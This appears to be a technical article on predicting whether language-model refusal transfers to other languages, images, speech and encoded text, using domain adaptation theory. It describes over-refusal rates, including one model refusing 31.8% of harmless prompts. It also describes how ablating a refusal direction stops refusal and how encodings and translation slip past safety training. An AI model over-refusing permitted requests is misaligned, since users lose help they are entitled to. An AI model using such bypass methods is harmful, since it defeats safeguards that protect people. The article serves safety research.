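# Predicting when refusal behavior transfers to new languages, images, speech and encoded text

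## Background: refusal training, input channels and internal representations

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Most of the training examples are plain text in a few languages, chiefly English, but people then use the model in many other languages and send it images, recordings and encoded text. Testers usually find out whether refusal transfers by trying harmful prompts in each new form and counting how many the model answers. Domain adaptation theory, a branch of machine learning, offers a possible shortcut because it bounds the error of a rule learned on one kind of data when it is applied to another. Researchers developed the theory for much simpler classifiers than today's language models, so how much it can predict about refusal is an open question.

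### How a model learns to refuse

A developer starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from a very large and varied collection. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model's parameters until those answers become likely. The examples include helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on overcautious models, credits Bianchi and colleagues (2023) with finding that making refusals about 5% of the examples is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

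Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *RISA* (2026) traces this history and recounts an early finding that a small amount of safety data improves safety, but too much makes a model refuse safe prompts.

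None of these methods has a term for language or format in its training objective. They reward the right behavior on the training prompts, so any internal rule that produces this behavior earns the same reward, whether it responds to the meaning of a request or to English words common in harmful requests. Only a prompt in another form would distinguish these two rules. The refusal policy therefore depends on the training examples as well as the objective, as *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) points out.

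Refusal can depend on wording even within English. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. One read like a dry engineering question, and the other sounded slightly more malicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a binary refusal boundary, which requires the model to either comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent.

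For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced refusal training with safe-completion training, which grades the model's answer. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, while a general answer that omits the dangerous details can get a high one. For a model trained this way, a refusal is only one of several acceptable responses to a risky request. However, much of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from smaller open ones such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, whose activations any researcher can read.

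### One request in five channels

The same request can reach a model in different forms, each of which is an input channel. A mild example is "How do I forge my doctor's signature?" A user could type it in English or Swahili ("Ninawezaje kughushi saini ya daktari wangu?"), photograph the English sentence on a sheet of paper, say it into a microphone, or write it in a simple code that replaces each letter with a number. A model that can understand all five versions should treat them alike, since the request is the same.

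The *source* is the distribution of inputs on which the model learned to refuse, and the *target* is the new distribution on which someone wants to predict its behavior. In the example, English text would be the source and spoken requests might be the target. Besides the channel, a distribution includes the topics people ask about, how they phrase their requests and what share of the requests is harmful. All of these may change together when a model reaches new users.

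Published safety data cover few input channels. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. Safety research also favors English. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of nearly 300 publications found a persistent and growing gap between languages.

Part of the reason, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), is that native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit for such sensitive work, and machine translation misses local content such as the name of a regional extremist group. Well-trained language models also often refuse when developers ask them to translate or rewrite the harmful prompts.

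Pretraining takes in text in many languages and formats without anyone having to write a suitable answer for each, so a model can come to understand a language in which it has seen few refusals or none. Outsiders can rarely measure this imbalance for a particular model. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, note that developers usually keep the make-up of their pretraining data private, and they use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. The theory compares a source with a target, so anyone applying it to most commercial models has to guess part of the source.

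### Layers, activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations, and together they form its representation of the input up to that point. Images and speech also reach the model as vectors, so researchers can compare all five versions of the signature request in the same space.

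In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in its internal representation space that controls refusal. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

The method is a difference of means. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract:

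r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The harmfulness score of an activation vector x is its projection onto r̂, the number r̂ · x, which measures how far x lies in that direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a model had only two activations per token, and that four English prompts gave these values:

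| Prompt | Activations | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Harmful B | (5, 7) | 8.6 |
| Harmless C | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Harmless D | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2), which gives r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The score of prompt A is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0, and the other scores are calculated the same way. A cutoff of 5.3, halfway between the two mean scores, sorts all four prompts correctly.

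Suppose prompt A, translated into Swahili, produces activations (5, 2) and so a score of 4.6. That is higher than either harmless prompt, so the model still carries some information that the request is harmful, but it is below a cutoff that worked perfectly in English. Aziz and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a harmful answer that can't be told apart from the output alone: the model may fail to recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm and fail to act on it. The invented Swahili prompt is closer to the second case.

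A high score shows only that the direction goes along with harmful prompts. Ablation and addition test whether it does anything. Ablation subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For prompt A, ablation subtracts 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from (5, 5) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Every prompt scores 0 after ablation, whether harmful or not. If the model now answers requests that it used to refuse, its refusals depended on the direction.

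Addition works the other way round:

x′ = x + α r̂

Here α sets the strength of the push. With α = 5, harmless prompt D moves from (3, 1) to (6, 5), and its score rises from 2.6 to 7.6, among those of the harmful prompts. If the model starts to refuse D, pushing along the direction is enough to produce refusal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, searched for the refusal direction by computing a candidate at every layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeping the one whose ablation reduced refusal most. To measure refusal with little compute, they compared the probability that the reply's first token was a typical refusal opening, such as "Sorry", with the probability of all other tokens. They ablated the chosen direction at all layers and token positions, but needed to add it at only one layer. A direction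 computed from English prompts also controlled refusal in other languages.

The direction also depends on how prompts are grouped before averaging. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) groups them by whether the model refused them, instead of by whether they are harmful. On English text, the two groupings nearly coincide for a well-trained model. They differ on a channel where refusal fails, because a harmful request that the model answers belongs with the harmful prompts under one method and with the accepted prompts under the other. A direction computed on such a channel could therefore represent either harmfulness or refusal, depending on the grouping.

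Later work has complicated the single-direction account. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reviews two of these findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens just after it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Arditi and colleagues had left open what their direction represents.

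Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals of hate speech, of impossible tasks and of questions with missing information. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, which was to make the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, with the two increasing roughly together. The refusal direction is therefore useful for comparing channels, but it does not fully explain how a model decides whether to refuse.

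### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Refusal can go wrong in two ways. *Harmful compliance* is a useful answer to a harmful request, and *over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless one. A forecast has to cover both, because a model that refused every request in Swahili would have no harmful compliance in that language but would be useless in it.

In a less extreme example, Neuwinger and colleagues built harmful prompts in 60 languages, along with harmless counterparts that keep the same sentence frame. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each complied with only 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts. But Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because the expert speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Since this uncertainty applies to both models, it is unlikely to explain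 all of the ninefold gap between them.

Some replies are neither refusals nor harmful compliance. A model that understands a language poorly may give a garbled or off-topic reply, and a tester who counts every non-refusal as dangerous will overstate the danger. A tester who counts every harmless reply as a refusal will mistake a lack of ability for the effect of safety training, and the apparent safety may disappear when the next model understands the language better.

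### Mismatched generalization and the task of prediction

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the transfer problem its usual name, *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers more domains than safety training, so a model has abilities in domains that safety training did not cover. The paper's clearest example was encoded text, and it also listed translation. Mismatched generalization was one of two explanations it gave for why GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both extensively safety-trained, could still produce answers that their developers had trained them to withhold. The other was competing objectives, where the objective of following instructions conflicts with the objective of safety.

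Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so their idea was a hypothesis. They thought it likely that safety training had contained nothing as unnatural as encoded requests. They also warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse, since new abilities would keep appearing outside the range of the safety data unless developers widened that range too.

Mismatched generalization explains a failure after someone has found it, but it doesn't measure how far from the source a channel can lie before refusal breaks down. English results are also a poor guide to this. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the original English prompts but 13.7% of the translations, while Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13% of the English prompts and 5.3% of the translations. Qwen3.5-27B barely changed, so a large gap is not inevitable. Developers' tests reflect some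 of this uncertainty. OpenAI, for example, evaluates disallowed requests that combine text and images separately, instead of assuming that the text results carry over (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

The most useful prediction would be a failure rate for a given model and channel, for example that the model will comply with 10% of harmful spoken requests and refuse 4% of harmless ones. An upper limit could also be useful if it were low enough to rule something out. A ranking would be less precise, but it would let testers start with the weakest channel. For example, a theory might predict that a model is more likely to fail on encoded text than on Swahili, and on Swahili than on speech, and test results would soon show whether that order was right. At the least, a theory should warn developers when a channel is so unlike the source that the English results are no guide. It should also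 avoid flagging channels where refusal holds, because a theory that flags every new channel doesn't help developers decide which ones to test.

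## The domain adaptation bound, term by term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result in domain adaptation theory. It gives an upper bound on a yes-or-no classifier's error rate in the target domain, using its error rate in the source domain and two measures of how the two differ. One of their examples was a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then used for a new user. Refusal has the same structure, and *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) applies an informal version of the bound to it, with training prompts as the source and unfamiliar attacks as the target.

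### Refusal as a yes-or-no classifier

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling over-refusal, describes ideal refusal as a function that equals 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for all others. A trained model only approximates this function, because it refuses each prompt with some probability between 0 and 1. The theorem needs a classifier that always outputs 0 or 1. A tester can get one by turning off random sampling, so the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and recording whether that reply is a refusal.

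The classifier's error is the share of prompts on which its decision differs from the ideal one. It counts both harmful prompts the model fails to refuse and harmless prompts it refuses, so its meaning depends on the mix of prompts. If 5% of requests are harmful, a model that answers everything has an error of 5%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same model has an error of 50%. A low upper bound on the error is therefore reassuring only if a large share of the target prompts are harmful. A garbled reply to a harmful prompt also counts as an error because the model hasn't refused, even though the reply isn't harmful compliance.

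### The theorem and its terms

Leaving aside the effect of limited samples, the theorem is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, S is the source and T is the target. The left side, ε_T(h), is the unknown error on the target. The source error, ε_S(h), is easy to measure with labeled English prompts.

H is a class of yes-or-no rules that includes h, and anyone who applies the theorem to a language model has to choose H. It could be every function the network can compute with some setting of its parameters, the linear rules on the activations at one layer, or just the possible cutoffs on the harmfulness score. A small class makes the theorem easier to use, but the result then covers the model only if the model's refusals follow a rule in that class.

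The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how differently the source and target look to rules in H. Take any two rules in the class and find how often they disagree with each other on source prompts and on target prompts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 × max over h′, h″ in H of | Pr_S[h′(x) ≠ h″(x)] − Pr_T[h′(x) ≠ h″(x)] |

The divergence ranges from 0 to 2 because its definition includes a factor of 2, which the ½ in the theorem cancels. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a bound that uses the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs. Nobody can estimate that distance reliably from a finite sample, and it includes differences that could not cause any rule in H to make an error.

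The joint error, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule in H achieves on the source and target together:

λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

The rule that achieves it is the ideal joint rule, h*.

A toy case puts numbers on all of this. Take the four invented English prompts from the harmfulness-score example, and suppose that their Swahili and spoken versions get the scores below:

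| Prompt | English text | Swahili text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 7.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Harmful B | 8.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Harmless C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Harmless D | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Let H be the set of all rules of the form "refuse if the score is above c". The model uses c = 5.3, and we treat the four prompts as the whole distribution. The model makes no mistakes in English, but it refuses nothing in Swahili, so its error there is 50%.

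Two cutoffs disagree on the prompts whose scores lie between them. The cutoffs 4 and 5.3 disagree on half of the Swahili prompts and none of the English ones. No other pair of cutoffs has a larger gap between the two languages, so half the divergence is 50%. A cutoff of 4 sorts all eight prompts correctly, so λ is zero. The bound is 0 + 50% + 0 = 50%, which equals the model's error on the Swahili prompts.

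Speech gives the same bound. The cutoffs 7.2 and 8 disagree on both harmful spoken prompts and on no English ones, so half the divergence is again 50%, and λ is again zero. But a cutoff of 5.3 classifies every spoken prompt correctly, so the real error is 0.

### Why the bound holds

The proof uses the triangle inequality for yes-or-no rules. The rate at which two rules disagree is at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with a third, because when two rules give different answers to a prompt, the third can't match both. This also holds when one of the rules is the correct labeling. In what follows, ε_T(h, h*) is the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target, and ε_S(h, h*) is the same rate on the source.

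1. Whenever h is wrong on a target prompt, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. Both rules belong to H, so their disagreement rates on the source and target can't differ by more than half the divergence. Therefore ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Therefore ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

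Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

For example, suppose a model is wrong on 2% of English prompts, the ideal joint rule is wrong on 1% of English prompts and 3% of spoken ones, and half the divergence is 10%. The model and the joint rule disagree on at most 3% of English prompts. Adding the 10% for divergence, they disagree on at most 13% of spoken prompts. The joint rule is wrong on 3% of spoken prompts, so the model is wrong on at most 16% of them.

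These steps don't depend on how the developer trained h, so the theorem applies to language models as well as spam filters. But the second step makes the bound looser than necessary, because it uses the pair of rules in H with the largest gap, and that pair may have nothing to do with h or h*. This happened with speech in the toy case.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

The divergence does not depend on the correct answers, so a tester can estimate it from unlabeled prompts. The tester collects equal numbers of source and target prompts, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its error e. The estimate, called the proxy A-distance, is 2(1 − 2e).

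Suppose the domain classifier marks a share p of the target prompts as "target" and wrongly marks a share q of the source prompts the same way. Its error is e = ½[(1 − p) + q], so p − q = 1 − 2e. This is the difference between the probabilities that the target and source distributions give to the region the classifier marks as "target". The distance is twice this difference, which gives the formula 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 50%) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier makes no errors.

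*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave this formula and the first version of the bound. It stated the bound for a fixed representation of the inputs, so the bound can apply to a model's activations as well as to raw text. This version added the whole A-distance, measured over the regions that single rules pick out, to the source error and λ. The proof, however, compares regions where two rules disagree. The 2010 version measures the divergence over those regions and adds only half of it.

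Now suppose that a model has a source error of 2%, and that a domain classifier from H mistakes English text for the new channel, or the reverse, only 1% of the time. The distance is 2(1 − 0.02) = 1.96, and half of it is 98%. Adding the source error gives 100%, before λ. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. Other values of e, with the same source error, give:

| Domain classifier's error e | Distance 2(1 − 2e) | Source error plus half the distance |
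|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 46% | 0.16 | 10% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 52% |
| 10% | 1.60 | 82% |
| 1% | 1.96 | 100% |

The bound limits target error to 10% only if the domain classifier is wrong 46% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. English and Swahili share few words, so a classifier that sees the raw text will separate them almost perfectly. Only a representation in which the two languages look nearly alike could give a useful bound.

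Perfect separation between written and spoken prompts makes the bound useless, largely regardless of how the deployed model refuses. Suppose H contains one rule that refuses every spoken prompt and no written ones, and another that never refuses. The two rules agree on every written prompt and disagree on every spoken one, so the divergence is 2, even though neither rule resembles the deployed model.

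The proxy estimates a distance based on the regions that single rules mark, while the theorem uses a distance based on the regions where two rules disagree. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) note that the first distance is never larger than the second. This holds if H contains a constant rule, such as "never refuse", because the region that any rule marks is then the region where it disagrees with the constant rule. Linear rules with an adjustable cutoff meet this condition, but the inequality can fail for a class that contains only one rule and its opposite. Any two rules in that class disagree either everywhere or nowhere, so the HΔH-divergence is 0 even if one rule separates the source and target perfectly.

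The domain classifier must also come from H. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with mixed source and target points that a linear classifier can't separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well. A tester who chooses linear rules for H and then trains a large neural network to tell the channels apart may get a larger distance than the one in the theorem.

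When both conditions hold, the proxy can be too low but not too high, apart from sampling error. Training may miss the best domain classifier, and finding the best linear one is computationally intractable in general. Even the best classifier may understate the HΔH term. In the toy case, the best single cutoff for telling speech from English is wrong on three prompts out of eight, which gives a distance of 0.5, while the HΔH-divergence is 1. A tester who used the proxy would report a ceiling of 25% when the theorem guarantees only a ceiling of 50%. A small proxy therefore does not show that the bound is low, although a large one, as in the 1.96 example, is enough to show that the bound is useless.

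Limited samples add another term. With v for the VC dimension of H (the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way) and m unlabeled prompts from each channel, the full theorem adds the following to the right side:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Linear rules on 4,096 activations have a VC dimension of 4,097. With 100,000 prompts from each channel and δ = 0.05, the finite-sample term is about 400%, so the bound would be useless even if the two channels were identical. Cutoffs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, which reduces the term to about 7% with the same number of prompts. This is a strong reason to prefer a class with a low VC dimension, provided one of its rules describes what the model does.

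### Why the joint error needs target labels

A large λ means that no rule in the class works well on both channels, so a rule that does well in English can't be relied on to do well in the target. Suppose that both harmful Swahili prompts in the toy case scored 2.8. A cutoff low enough to catch them would also refuse harmless prompt C in English, which scored 3.0. The best compromise, a cutoff of 2.7, gets one English prompt in four wrong and all the Swahili prompts right, so λ is 25%. A tester can't work this out from the scores alone, because it depends on which Swahili prompts are harmful.

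Estimating λ requires labeled target data, because λ includes the error of h* on the target, and measuring that error requires correct answers to compare against. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) remark that anyone with enough labeled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible and left it out. They had reason to, since a classifier that gives positive words large positive weights and negative words large negative weights should work for both books and kitchenware.

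Target labels for refusal are often easy to get, because a harmful request normally stays harmful when translated or read aloud. But a tester who has labeled spoken prompts can run the model on them and measure the target error directly, so the bound is unnecessary. The bound would be most useful where labels are hard to get, such as for logs of real requests in a language that nobody at the company reads, but λ is unknown there.

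Later bounds mostly share this weakness. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds and found that 22 contained a term that could not be estimated without target labels, usually λ or a similar term. Two of the three exceptions rely on overlap, the condition that every possible target input could also occur in the source, which clearly does not hold between English and Swahili text.

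There is some evidence that λ is often small. In *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) studied more than 12,000 models on five collections of image and text datasets with known target labels. They looked for a single rule that made few errors on both the source and target samples, and its combined error was very often close to 0. However, a flexible rule can fit its training samples without working as well on new data. Their upper limits on λ itself varied much more. None of their datasets concerned refusal.

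### Other losses and divergences for the classifier in use

The original theorem counts every error equally. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the approach to other loss functions, which give a cost to each difference between two outputs. For refusal, the loss could be the gap between a model's probability of refusing and the ideal value of 0 or 1, which would avoid having to turn each probability into a yes or no. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change in expected loss between any two rules when the distribution changes:

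disc_L(S, T) = max over h′, h″ in H of | E_S[L(h′(x), h″(x))] − E_T[L(h′(x), h″(x))] |

If the loss is 1 for different answers and 0 for equal ones, this is half the HΔH-divergence. Their bound holds for any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. It replaces the source error and λ with three quantities: the lowest loss of any rule in H on the target, the expected source loss between h and the best source rule, and the expected source loss between the best source rule and the best target rule.

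Neither bound is always lower than the other. Mansour and colleagues give an extreme case in which H contains only one rule. If that rule has 10% error on both source and target, and the discrepancy is 0, their bound is 10%. The Ben-David bound is 30%, because it counts the source error once by itself and again within λ. But computing the Mansour bound still requires target labels, because the best target rule and its loss both depend on them.

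A different improvement is to stop considering every pair of rules. Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, fixed one rule of the pair to be the best source rule and let only the other vary. Their distance can never exceed the discrepancy distance, and a tester can estimate it without target labels. Sicilia and colleagues fixed the first rule to be h, the classifier actually in use:

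d_hΔH(S, T) = max over h′ in H of | Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

They omit the doubling, so this term replaces ½ d_HΔH in the bound. The proof still works because its second step only compares h with h*. The new term is never larger than the old one and is sometimes much smaller. For speech in the toy case, it is 25% instead of 50%. Training also affects the classifier-specific divergence. Sicilia and colleagues point out, however, that the HΔH-divergence is the same for a carefully trained network as for one with random parameters, as long as the class stays the same.

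A tester can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to agree with the model on source prompts and disagree with it on target prompts, then training another to do the reverse. The estimate uses whichever classifier does better at its task, and the better it does, the larger the estimated divergence. As with the proxy A-distance, imperfect training makes the estimate too low.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also start from the classifier in use, but they remove λ. Their disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which h and another rule disagree on the target, minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If the other rule is the correct labeling, the discrepancy equals the rise in h's error from source to target. Computing this rise requires labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg instead search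 a class of simple rules, such as linear ones, for a "critic" with the largest discrepancy. They assume that the correct labeling's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Under that assumption, the target error is at most the source error plus the critic's discrepancy.

The disagreement bound could help with channels that are easy to tell apart. The HΔH bound is always useless when H contains both a constant rule and a rule that separates the source and target perfectly. The disagreement bound can still be informative in that case, because a critic has to agree with the model on English prompts while contradicting it on spoken ones, and there may be no simple rule that does both. However, the disagreement bound requires an assumption about the correct labeling that we cannot confirm from unlabeled prompts. Rosenfeld and Garg note that it is impossible to bound the error under distribution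 shift without some such assumption.

### What an upper limit can predict

All of these results give an upper limit on the target error. A limit of 3% would rule out widespread failure on an untested channel, but a limit of 100% would not be evidence of failure. In the toy case, the limit was 50% both for Swahili, where the model refused none of the harmful prompts, and for speech, where it made no mistakes.

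In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, then applied it to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance between the two kinds of text was 1.796, close to the maximum, and the program mislabeled 25.3% of the biomedical words. Random combinations of the features reduced the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the random combinations also discarded much of the information the program needed, and the program fitted even the financial news poorly. The example shows that the distance alone is a poor predictor of the error.

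Low bounds on error are rare in practice. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to favor the theory. All four bounds exceeded 100% error. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to make a better initial guess at the network's parameters, which reduced the penalty for limited samples. Refusal on a new channel is a harder case than either task because the source and target may not overlap at all.

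The individual terms may still be useful for comparing channels. In the 2010 experiments on product reviews, the estimated distances were far too large to use as forecasts of the error rate, and Ben-David and colleagues did not intend them that way. But classifiers trained on reviews from more distant product categories made more errors on the target reviews, which were about clothing.

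## Why similar representations do not guarantee transfer

If a model represents English text and speech in almost the same way, it is tempting to conclude that refusal will carry over. The bound supports that conclusion only when the joint error λ is small too, and four points are enough to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose that a model reduces every request to a single number, 0 or 1, and that half of the requests in each channel are harmful:

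| Request | English text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

In each channel, half the requests give 1 and half give 0, so the two distributions are identical and the divergence between them is zero. A model that refuses whenever the number is 1 makes no mistakes in English, but in speech it answers every harmful request and refuses every harmless one.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because λ is also 100%. A rule has to treat each number the same way in both channels, but the correct answers are opposite, so it gets wrong in speech whatever it gets right in English. Without labels for the spoken requests, a tester can measure only the source error and the divergence, which are both zero.

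*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a continuous version in which matching the distributions causes the failure. In refusal terms, source requests are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are harmful above −½, while target requests are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are harmful below 1½. The rule "refuse anything between −½ and 1½" is correct for both, so λ is zero. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both distributions evenly between 0 and 1, but the harmful requests are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. The divergence has fallen to zero and λ has risen to 100%. This is a case of conditional shift, in which the correct answer for the same representation differs between the source and the target.

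### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learning method can, in general, avoid the problem by studying unlabeled target prompts. Their learner receives any number of labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples, and they evaluate its classifier on the target. They examined three assumptions: small divergence, small λ, and covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same.

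Small divergence and small λ are sufficient together, as the bound implies. Covariate shift can't replace either condition, as two theorems show. One assumes covariate shift and small λ, and the other assumes covariate shift and small divergence. In both cases, for every learner and every sample size, some task meets the two assumptions but leaves the learner with at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

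The construction for small divergence uses closely spaced points on a line, for example harmfulness scores from 1 to 100. The source prompts have the odd scores and are all harmless. The target prompts have the even scores, and are all harmless in world A and all harmful in world B. H contains the rules of the form "refuse if the score is above c".

1. Covariate shift holds in both worlds. No score occurs in both channels, so no score can have two different answers.
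2. The divergence is small. Two cutoffs disagree on a run of consecutive scores, and any such run contains equal numbers of odd and even scores, give or take one. One score is 2% of a channel, so half the divergence is 2%.
3. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it has no basis for choosing between them. Refusing a target prompt is right in world B and wrong in world A, which means that the errors of any classifier in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world, the error is 50% or more.

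The two worlds differ only in λ. It is zero in world A, where a rule that never refuses is always right, and 98% in world B, because the best cutoff there catches only the prompt that scores 100. The construction would also work if the channels had scores in common, since Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the missing points a very small probability would leave the result unchanged.

In the construction for covariate shift with small λ, the target prompts all come from a region that is rare in the source. A rule can refuse every prompt in that region or none of them with little effect on its source error. λ is therefore small whichever behavior is correct, but the learner again can't tell which one is. The divergence in this construction is close to its maximum.

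Covariate shift holds automatically between English text and audio recordings because, like the odd and even scores, they have no inputs in common. Assuming it therefore doesn't help a tester predict whether refusal will transfer, even though it looks like the safest assumption to make about refusal, since a request to forge a doctor's signature is harmful in any channel.

The theorems don't show that refusal will fail in Swahili or speech. They assume a learner that has no information about how source and target inputs correspond, but a language model may have learned from translations in its pretraining data that a Swahili sentence means the same as an English one. This learned correspondence could well be why refusal transfers when it does. A guarantee of transfer would need an assumption about the correspondence, which neither unlabeled prompts nor the covariate shift assumption can replace.

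### When the share of harmful requests differs

Matching causes another problem when the source and target contain different shares of harmful requests. Suppose 50% of the prompts in a safety dataset are harmful, compared with 1% of real traffic. If the representations of the two have exactly the same distribution, the model must refuse the same share of both, so it will make mistakes on at least one of them.

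Zhao and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the combined error:

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²

Y stands for the correct labels and Z for the representations. The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. The distance d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. In the paper, this divergence ranges from 0 to 1, so the logarithms must be base 2 (with natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.69).

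With b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and an average harmful share of 25.5%, the divergence between the labels is:

b(0.255) − ½ [b(0.5) + b(0.01)] = 0.819 − ½ (1 + 0.081) = 0.279

The distance is √0.279 = 0.528. If the representations match exactly, the second distance is zero, and the combined error is at least ½ × 0.528² = 13.9%.

The true minimum is much higher. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a stronger bound for two groups of people that also applies to source and target. The combined error on source and target is at least the difference between their shares of harmful inputs, minus the total variation distance between their representations. With exact matching, that distance is zero, so the combined error is at least 50% − 1% = 49%.

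Let p be the share of prompts that the model refuses, which is the same for the source (the safety data) and the target (real traffic). The source error is at least the gap between p and 50%, and the target error is at least the gap between p and 1%. These gaps add up to at least 49%, so the two errors do too. A model that makes no mistakes on the safety data has p = 50%, so it also refuses half of real traffic and is wrong to refuse at least 49 of every 100 prompts there.

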